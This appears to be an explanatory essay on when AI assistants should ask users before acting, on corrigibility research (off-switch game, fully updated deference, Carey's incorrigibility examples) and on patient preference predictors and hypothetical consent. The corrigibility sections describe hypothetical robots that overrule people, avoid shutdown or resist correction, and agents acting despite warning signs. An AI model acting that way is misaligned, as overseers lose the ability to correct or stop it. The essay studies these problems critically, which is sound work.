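In Anthropic's experiment with coding testers, k was 0.136. For that k and a loss of €500, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 99.8 to about 98.5 per cent, so the assistant should ask a careless person less often.

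Improving the question is worth more here than dropping it. At a probability of 98.5 per cent, acting without asking costs Ana €7.50 per request on average. A prompt she barely reads saves €1.02 of that, about as much as it costs her. A clearer question that took €3 worth of her attention but let her catch 90 per cent of bad requests would save €6.75. Asking less often probably helps too. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts, so a needless question may lower k for the next one.

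*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and describes how prompts fail in practice. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompting, and in 31, prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a setup script, for example, also approves whatever code is inside it. Ana's assistant could make the same mistake by asking "Send document 4 to reception?" when document 4 is her passport scan.

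### Which question to ask

The rule above is a special case of a general method called the value of information. A question is worth the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent calculates this for several possible questions and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

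Ana's non-refundable ticket costs $60 less than a refundable one, and her dislike of it is equally likely to be $0, $100 or $400, so without more information the assistant buys the refundable ticket. Active inverse reward design would rate two questions about the non-refundable ticket equally, at 0.92 bits of expected information each, but they differ in value.

- If it asks whether she would accept a $60 discount, there is one chance in three that she says yes and gains $60, so the question is worth $20.
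- If it asks about a $200 discount, there are two chances in three that she says yes. Her dislike could then be $0 or $100, and the non-refundable ticket would gain her $10 on average, so the question is worth about $7.

If asking costs $10, only the question about $60 is worthwhile.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a flight task. In the flight task, the agent saw five rounds of a user's choices and then picked the flight she would prefer from three new ones. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the penalty for asking a question, so the results don't show how much an interruption would bother a real person. The calculation also relies on a language model's estimates of what the user wants and how she would answer.

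### What the rule leaves out

The thresholds are close to 100 per cent, where calibration is hardest to check. If the model predicted Ana's approval correctly 40 times in a row, its true error rate could be as high as 7 per cent. That would justify acting without asking her only when a mistake is less than about 14 times as bad as a question. To support a threshold of 99.8 per cent, her developers would need about 1,500 correct predictions without an error, and those predictions would be evidence only about similar requests.

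A single figure for L also doesn't show rare disasters or whether Ana can undo a harm. Most passport copies cause no trouble, but one that reaches a fraudster could cost her thousands, and nobody has good data on how often that happens. If she can cancel a booking for free within a day, though, the assistant can make it and tell her. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by including the user's possible correction in the value of acting.

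The rule treats each act separately, but small acts can add up. Twenty €15 upgrades might each pass the test and together put Ana €300 over budget. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside it. Ana might let her assistant publish her travel dates on a conference website, and later her home address, without noticing that anyone who sees both can tell when her flat will be empty. A useful prompt asking her to approve publishing the address would mention that her travel dates are already public.

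Finally, the rule treats a question as a burden unless it prevents a mistake. But Ana may enjoy choosing a hotel, and her answer may improve later predictions. She may also mind her assistant spending her money without permission, even when it buys the right ticket, and more accurate predictions wouldn't remove that objection.

### The off-switch game

So far, the developers have decided when the assistant asks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a system that tries to serve a person would have its own reason to let her overrule it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot values only what is good for the human, but it is unsure whether the act is good for her.

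Suppose a ticket is worth €40 to Ana if she wants it and costs her €60 if she doesn't. Suppose also that asking her is free and that she always decides correctly.

| Probability that she wants it | Buy at once | Do nothing | Let her decide | Gain over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −€20 | €0 | €16 | €16 |
| 75% | €15 | €0 | €30 | €15 |
| 95% | €35 | €0 | €38 | €3 |
| 100% | €40 | €0 | €40 | €0 |

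If the assistant is 75 per cent sure she wants the purchase, buying at once is worth 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = €15. Letting her decide is worth 0.75 × 40 = €30, because she stops the purchase when she doesn't want it. The €15 gain is (1 − q)L, the same saving as in the act-or-ask rule, and it shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes certain she wants the purchase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by letting a rational human decide, and that it gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad for her.

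This result requires her decision to depend on what is good for her. If she makes mistakes and the robot's belief follows a normal distribution, the gain is

gain = σ² × s − |μ| × P(override)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about the act's value, and s is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the act rises with that value. P(override) is the probability that she goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and less when it is confident or the human is erratic.

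In the ticket example, suppose Ana gives the wrong answer one time in ten. When the assistant is 75 per cent confident, letting her decide is worth €25.50, more than buying at once. At 95 per cent it is worth €33.90, less than the €35 from buying, so the assistant would overrule her. Overruling someone is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car shouldn't offer a toddler an off switch. But a confident assistant that rated Ana's judgment poorly would also overrule her. Making the assistant artificially uncertain would strengthen its reason to wait for her answer, but in their simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful.

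### Obedience when the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that receives an order in each round, uses the orders to estimate what the person giving them cares about, and then decides whether to obey. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her does better by sometimes disobeying, because it can correct her mistakes.

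A robot that predicts what a person wants can do better than one that follows every order, but a wrong model can reverse this advantage. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and in the long run it still gained the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer too many features to too few.

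If Ana's assistant knows only fares and travel times, and assumes that she wants less of both, it can't explain why she would order a five-hour flight for €200 when a three-hour flight costs €150. It would treat the order as a mistake and book the cheaper flight, even though she had asked for the other one because a colleague was on it.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as ten orders. For each order, it checks whether the preferences that best explain that order alone would lead it to the same action. If the model is complete, they nearly always should, because almost any order is the best one under some set of preferences. If they often don't, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying.

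A wrong starting belief can also make a person's behaviour useless as a correction. In a block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that initially assigns the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds builds the wrong structure whatever the human does. The robot interprets her actions with standard inverse reinforcement learning, and her best moves fit both goals, so it can't infer from them which one she has.

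### Fully updated deference

An objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts from the case in the last row of the ticket table. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as part of a dispute with the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. A system defers to a person because her decision is evidence of what she wants, but it can also learn this by observing her. Once it has learned all it can, her attempt to stop it gives it no new information, so it has no reason to defer. If its conclusion is wrong, it will resist correction just as it would if its designers had given it the wrong goal.

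The system may resist being switched off even before it finishes learning. Suppose it is considering three plans, one worth 10 to the person and the others worth nothing, and it doesn't know which is which. If she switches it off, she will achieve 6 on her own. Guessing now has an expected value of only 3.3, so the system should accept being switched off. But if it could avoid the switch, find out which plan is right and then carry it out, it would expect 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game, and a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide.

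In one example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes that action whatever she orders, even an ordinary shutdown, because it expects to do better by ignoring her. She loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases.

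If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty version will avoid the situation in which she could shut it down, if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only matches what the robot would otherwise expect to gain, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the shutdown button leaves it slightly worse or better off.

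Carey also shows how a faulty robot can pass Milli and colleagues' test. In Ana's case, the assistant might record both holding a ticket and buying one as "reserve". It would correctly predict all ten of her orders to hold tickets, and then start buying tickets instead.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that a system that has considered the person's true wishes and reasoned correctly will be right once it has learned everything, so its refusal to switch off would then be good for her. On this view, the real problem is wrong assumptions, which are a risk for any method. This diagnosis seems correct, but the danger remains, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the system's assumptions are wrong. Models of people often leave out things those people care about, and behaviour alone can't separate people's goals from their mistakes.

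Another reply is that a system will take a long time to reach the fully updated state, and people can correct it while it is still unsure. This is more convincing for a travel assistant than for a system powerful enough to act on its conclusions before anyone notices. Some researchers also hope that a system could learn that people want to be able to correct it, which may be much easier than learning everything else they value.

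Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. For the same reason, Ana's stop button and spending limit should not depend on her assistant's model of her.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

An agent can ask too often or too rarely, and recent experiments have found both. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave language models puzzles about apartments, meetings and similar choices. The model should act if one option is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If one hotel is best whether Ana cares more about quiet or about location, her assistant needn't ask which matters more. If no hotel fits her budget, asking about her tastes won't help, so the assistant should suggest changing the budget.

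GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6 per cent of 4,320 tasks. It was wrong in about 14 per cent of the tasks where it should have acted, but in under 1 per cent of those where it should have asked or proposed a change. Claude 5 Sonnet's errors were similarly one-sided. On a separate set of paired tasks, Astra got both tasks in a pair right 76.7 per cent of the time, which rose to 98.3 per cent when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. Some of the needless questions may therefore come from unclear instructions rather than a habit of asking.

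Agents using tools tended to make the opposite error. For Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, 17 models attempted 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, and refuse or ask for clarification in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks that they should have completed, but held back correctly in only 59.1 per cent of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. (GPT-6 Astra was not among the models tested.)

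The models were no more careful when a task would change something, such as a bank balance, than when it only required a report. Seven of them cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74 per cent of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent carried on after receiving the warning sign from a tool.

These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues' puzzles include all the relevant facts from the start, while Liu and colleagues' agents often had to notice a problem halfway through a job. Ana's assistant works more like the agents in *AgentAbstain*, so it is probably safer for its developers to require a check before any step she can't undo than to wait until the model is uncertain.

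When an agent asks also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points. In one set of tasks, agents missing part of the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 per cent of the time. Supplying the missing part a tenth of the way through raised this to 78 per cent, but supplying it halfway through raised it to only 44 per cent. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. Some of these results rest on as few as five combinations of task and model.

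When the agents could choose to ask questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, too late to help much with a missing goal. If Ana's assistant doesn't know whether she is going to Vienna only for the talk or staying for the weekend, it should ask before it compares flights, but it can ask about her seat later.

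Training can improve these habits. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions and discovering what was missing. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, also report gains from training models to clarify incomplete requests and correct false premises. But training on tasks with one right answer teaches an agent to recognize when it lacks a fact, and doesn't teach it how much a particular person minds being interrupted. The developers of Ana's assistant could estimate that from her record of which questions she skips and how often her answers change what the assistant does.

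## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot speak

A hospital often can't ask a patient what they want, whereas Ana's assistant can always ask her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when doctors needed a key decision. Somebody else then has to choose, sometimes within hours. Researchers were therefore testing how well one person can predict another's choices long before anyone built a digital twin.

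When a patient can't make a medical decision, most US states give it to a surrogate, who is either someone the patient named or the closest relative on a list set by law. The surrogate is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. If a woman in a coma needs dialysis, her husband should try to predict whether she would have accepted it, not decide based on whether he would want it in her place.

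Substituted judgment is the middle step in a widely accepted order. If the patient has stated her wishes, for example in an advance directive (a document that sets out which treatments she would accept), the surrogate follows them. If she hasn't, he predicts what she would choose. If nobody knows anything about her values, he chooses what is in her best interests. Most people never write an advance directive, and many directives don't cover the situation that arises.

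*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want it to continue.

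### How well families predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 studies. In each, patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate. In several studies, doctors did worse than relatives.

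An accuracy of 68 per cent means little without the base rate. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) published enough detail to calculate the base rate for one set of decisions. They interviewed 200 patients who had come to a Michigan emergency department for something other than a stroke, along with a companion each patient named as surrogate. Each patient made four choices about an imagined stroke. The surrogates faced the same choices, then rated how sure they were that the patient had chosen the same way.

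The pairs agreed 76.5 per cent of the time. To find out how much of that was luck, Bryant and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as unrelated answers would. In one scenario, 97.5 per cent of both patients and surrogates wanted a clot-dissolving drug. If their answers had been unrelated, the pairs would still have agreed with probability 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951. They agreed 96 per cent of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

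| Choice | Patients saying yes | Pairs agreeing | Chance agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of giving every patient the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug, instead of no treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 95.1% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| A clot-removal procedure, instead of the drug | 9.5% | 87% | 86.0% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| An ordinary clinical trial, instead of the drug | 21.5% | 74% | 70.8% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
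| A trial that shifts patients towards the better treatment | 58% | 49% | 50.0% | −0.02 | 58.0% |

Bryant and colleagues warn against reading too much into the low kappas. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero, a problem called the kappa paradox. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96, 0.87, 0.63 and −0.01 for the four choices. They conclude from these values that surrogates predict well for standard treatments and less well for research.

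Overall accuracy measures how often a patient would get the treatment she wanted. But a hospital needs a surrogate to identify the patient who doesn't want what most people want, and the surrogates rarely could. They identified one of the five patients who would have refused the standard drug and two of the nineteen who wanted the procedure. Giving every patient the most common answer would have been more accurate than the surrogates in all four scenarios, although in the last one it would have been hard to guess in advance which answer that was.

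The surrogates seemed overconfident. Their average certainty ranged from 7.5 out of 10, for the trial on which they predicted no better than chance, to 8.4. The patients were 46 years old on average and could not answer "undecided", so real stroke patients and their families may differ.

### From population to person

If relatives mostly fail to spot the exceptions, a rule that ignores exceptions should do about as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts that she doesn't. They based it on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5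 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. (Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the Patient Preference Predictor. They proposed a large survey that would record people's characteristics, attitudes and experiences, along with the treatments they would want. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the predictor. Doctors and families could use the prediction in discussion, follow it unless the surrogate objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

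The stroke data give some reason to doubt that letting the surrogate object is a sensible compromise. For the clot-removal procedure, a population model would have predicted "no" for every patient. Surrogates said "yes" for 11 patients and were right about two, so objections in all 11 cases would have made the predictions less accurate. But surrogates who had seen the prediction might object less often and for better reasons, such as remembering something the patient once said.

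Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first such predictor with machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

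The comparison with partners is the most informative, because the models and the partners were predicting the same answers. The 70.6 per cent figure is also slightly above the older review's 68 per cent, but that comparison matters less because the review covered different scenarios and may have had a different base rate. Even the demographic model beat the partners, so beating them is stronger evidence that partners predict poorly than that personal data is valuable. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes the field as a race towards more personalised predictors, driven by the assumption that more detailed data will bring them closer to what patients truly want.

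Earp and colleagues' 2024 proposal is the most personal. Their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on material about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about imagined treatments. Doctors could then ask it what S would want. It would also predict how she would want the decision made, including how much her family should be involved, and how strongly she held each preference.

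The P4 is still mostly an idea. In April 2026, its proposers said they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early version, but this is the developers' own figure, and it too should be compared with a base rate.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, draw encouragement from Park and colleagues' interview-based twins, arguing that 85 per cent accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. However, the twins' 85 per cent is normalised accuracy, while the surrogates' 68 per cent is plain accuracy. The twins' figure also comes from a general social survey that was not about medical treatment and offered more than two answers to many questions,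 so it can't show whether a P4 would predict a patient's choices better than a surrogate would.

Tests closer to medicine have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70 per cent of treatment choices from a sample of each patient's other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample questions to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off. An apparently related poster from Duke University, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used 50 synthetic patients derived from real choices about cancer care. Synthetic patients tend to be easier to predict than real ones.

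*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney brought little or no systematic improvement in their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted the person's other decisions with 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 per cent in another. Choosing between strangers differs from choosing one's own treatment, but the result suggests that a simple fitted model may make better use of a patient's answers than a language model that is only shown them.

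### The wrong kind of data

Suppose a survey shows that 90 per cent of young women with a background like S's would refuse tube feeding. Some philosophers object to using this figure even if it correctly predicts that she would refuse. She would never have given her age or education as a reason for refusing, and they think respecting her autonomy means deciding for reasons she would have accepted.

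Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to meet this objection, since it would draw on what the patient wrote and chose. Critics replied that a language model still can't understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answered in 2026 that a family can benefit from knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment, even without knowing why. They added that a P4 could show the family evidence, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to live unable to communicate, and the family could judge how much weight to give it.

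The reply seems good enough for a tool that only informs a decision. A husband who isn't sure what his wife would want already relies partly on what most people want, and he is right to. But the objection still applies to preferences that result from unfair treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A population model could learn this pattern and attribute mistrust to a Black patient who felt none. Leaving ethnicity out, however, would make the model less accurate for Black patients who do feel that mistrust.

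### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026) poses a dilemma for the P4 in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's records show what she wanted, doctors and relatives should read them directly, because they can then see when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning removes this context. If her records don't show what she wanted, the model will rely on patterns in its general training data. Its guess may still be correct, but only in the way a population model's would be, even if the answer sounds like her.

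Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret the statements.

Earp and colleagues' own example supports her argument. If an email shows that the grandfather dreaded being unable to communicate, a search could find it and nobody would need to simulate him. The evidence on twins also supports her. Facebook posts did not consistently help them, and they do worst on new subjects, and intensive care would be new to most people.

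Her dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which the evidence is personal but has to be combined. Suppose Ana has answered 20 questions about imagined treatments. A model fitted to her answers gives each extra year of life a weight of 0.5, and permanent dependence on carers a weight of −1.2. A treatment that offers two years with dependence scores 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, and one that offers a single year without it scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 67 per cent probability that she would choose the shorter life. Her records would contain no statement about these two treatments, but the prediction still rests on trade-offs she made herself.

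So the objection is strong against a language model trained on old emails and posts, but much weaker against a model fitted to a patient's answers about treatment. The 2024 proposal allows both kinds of data. It also seems better to show the family which answers a prediction depends on, as a retriever would, than to have the model reply in the patient's voice.

### Displacing planning and families

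A model fitted to a patient's own medical answers can only be used for patients who have already answered some medical questions. Another objection is that people who have to answer questions in advance could write an advance directive instead. Funer and Hempeler say that a directive is better evidence than a prediction because it records a preference the patient actually formed. They also regard a directive as the patient's own act of deciding, which a prediction is not. They want at least as much effort to go into digital tools that help people plan as into prediction.

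Earp and colleagues reply that health systems have promoted advance planning for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning influenced treatment at the end of life or made care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a fair answer to the claim that planning will make prediction unnecessary, because some patients will always arrive without a usable directive. But it doesn't show that prediction would do better, and nobody has shown that a P4 improves care either.

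Critics have suggested that a P4 could draft a person's directive while she is well, for her to correct and approve. This is the most promising suggestion, and Earp and colleagues welcome it. Her approval would make the directive her own statement rather than a guess, and her corrections would show where the model goes wrong. She would have to review the directive from time to time, because many seriously ill patients change their minds.

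Other critics worry that a relative who disagrees with the model's prediction may feel he has to prove it wrong, and that a single number may be hard to resist in a crisis. Earp and colleagues answer that families already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, that using a P4 would be optional unless the patient was known to have wanted it, and that people would still be responsible for the decision. They suggest that a disagreement could help if it led a son to notice that he was arguing from his own needs rather than his mother's wishes.

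These safeguards protect families who decline to see the prediction more than those who have seen it, because relatives who then choose differently will remember the number. Earp and colleagues accept that such conflicts could cause stress and that only testing will show how much. This objection hardly applies to a patient with no family or friends to speak for her, and a prediction may be the only evidence of what she in particular would want.

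### What surrogates want

Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. They asked about a population-based predictor, not a P4. Twenty-one would support its use if it made surrogates more accurate. Some thought it would give them a starting point or remind them whose wishes were supposed to count. A woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years said it might be reassuring to know that other people had contributed to it.

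Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who had made end-of-life decisions. Much of the distress comes from not knowing what the patient wanted, so a good prediction could relieve it. But a prediction could also add to the distress of surrogates who already feel sure what the patient wanted, as several of those interviewed did, because their confidence seems to protect them even when they are wrong.

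Despite support for the tool, 24 of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use it, generally because the surrogate has to take responsibility for the result. Some feared that hospitals would otherwise use predictions to deny expensive care. Several also said they decided by what was best for the patient rather than what she would have chosen, thereby rejecting substituted judgment.

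Patients seem to disagree. In earlier surveys, most preferred a method that predicted their wishes more accurately over one that spared their families stress. The interviews covered a small sample from four urban hospitals, so how much they disagree is uncertain, but a more accurate model wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Howard and colleagues recommend that patients and surrogates discuss in advance how the surrogate will decide, and that a patient who can't reach agreement consider naming a different surrogate.

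### Why accuracy is hard to check

Ana's developers can compare a predicted booking with a real one. Earp and colleagues give four reasons why doctors can't check a prediction about a patient in the same way. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and she can't be asked now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never say whether they were right. If she recovers, illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

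Researchers therefore present imagined situations to people who can still decide for themselves, and every accuracy figure given above for surrogates and predictors comes from a test of this kind. A healthy person's answer about life in a coma may not match what she would want when close to one. Surrogates also answer under easier conditions in these tests than at a real bedside, where Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that grief and stress make them less accurate. As in other tests, people's inconsistency limits the accuracy of any method.

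Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they regain it. This would bring the tests closer to real decisions, but it would miss sudden cases like S's, in which nobody had reason to ask beforehand.

Developers of a P4 also have to decide which answer counts as correct. Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should look for the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. In their example, a patient would refuse an intravenous drug because she fears needles, and they don't think doctors should withhold it for that reason. But in a test that compares predictions with stated choices, predicting "accept" would count as an error. If developers could dismiss such errors by appealing to her deeper values, no answer she gave would count against the model. Developers could avoid this by asking people, while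 they are well, which of their own refusals they would want doctors to overrule.

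## Whether a correct prediction can replace consent

Suppose Ana's model never makes a mistake. It predicts that she would agree to send the Viennese hotel a copy of her passport, so the assistant sends it without asking, even though she is at her desk and could answer in ten seconds. Many people would think the assistant should have asked. The rule for when to ask would not require it to, because under that rule the only reason to ask is to prevent mistakes.

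### The case for asking anyway

Consent can turn a theft into a gift, or a trespass into a visit. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch (2017) describes giving consent as exercising a normative power, which is an ability to change people's rights and duties by deciding to. A power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. Ana could let the assistant share her passport, but she hasn't done so.

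The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument against John Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). Rawls had defended principles of justice by claiming that people would have agreed to them if they hadn't known their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two people playing poker who find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. Dworkin thinks this shows at most that throwing the hand in is fair, because an agreement the player never made can't commit him to anything.

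In another of Dworkin's examples, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't justify making him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, if Ana reads on Tuesday that the hotel has leaked its guests' data, Monday's prediction that she would approve doesn't justify sending her passport on Wednesday.

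This doesn't settle the case of the perfect model, because Ana would say yes if asked now. Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man who would have agreed to it. The man was inclined to accept at the time, so he "has lost nothing by not being consulted". The question is whether the same is true of Ana.

If the assistant had asked, she could have found out why the hotel needs a copy, offered to show her passport at the desk instead, or agreed only if the hotel deleted the file afterwards. She could also have refused for no reason. The abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, reports studies in which ordinary people treated consent as valid if the person was capable of making decisions, even if that particular decision wasn't rational or authentic. Presumably a refusal for no reason is valid too.

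A defender of prediction can answer that a perfect model would predict all this, including that Ana would want the file deleted, and the assistant could make deletion a condition. This deals with bargaining and conditions as long as the assistant negotiates them with the hotel, since the hotel isn't bound by a request that nobody made.

A correct prediction is a weaker answer to the complaint that the decision was Ana's to make. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Ana might likewise say yes if asked and still mind not being asked. A model can predict her answers correctly every time without anyone having tested whether it can predict when she would mind. If it could predict both, it would sometimes predict that she wants to be asked, and the assistant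 would have to ask her.

Some people also value taking part, and they would lose that even if the prediction that replaced their consent were perfect. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, participants judged separately how much work an agent should do and who should have authority over important decisions. Their answers reflected trust and money, as well as the value they placed on doing some activities themselves.

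### When a prediction seems to be enough

In other cases, a prediction seems to justify acting. Doctors give blood to an unconscious patient who would have wanted it. A stranger wakes a sleeping passenger at the last stop. A friend borrows a phone charger while its owner is out of the room.

One objection is that the prediction doesn't help justify the transfusion even here. If the patient would have agreed, she would have had a reason, such as wanting to live, and that reason seems to justify the transfusion by itself. Enoch answers by comparing two unconscious patients who have equally strong reasons to live. One would have accepted blood, but the other is a Christian Scientist who is committed on religious grounds to refusing it. Treating the second patient is at least more troubling, and the natural explanation is that she would not have consented. Treating the first patient would be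 permissible whether she would have accepted from fear of death, love of her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, so her hypothetical consent can explain the permission better than any particular reason behind it.

Like Earp and colleagues, Enoch thinks doctors may treat a patient who would have refused only because he fears needles, at least while he is unconscious. The patient may see his fear as something to overcome, while the Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment and wants to keep it. A model that predicts only answers could correctly predict "no" for both patients without capturing the difference that Enoch thinks matters.

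Enoch explains these judgments by separating two concerns about autonomy: non-alienation, the concern that a person's life should follow her deep commitments, and sovereignty, the concern that some decisions are hers to make. He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at risk, but he should have the last word on how much salt he eats. He argues that hypothetical consent can address non-alienation but not sovereignty, which requires respect for the decision a person actually makes. He considers sovereignty so important in sex that no claim about what someone would have agreed to can override her refusal.

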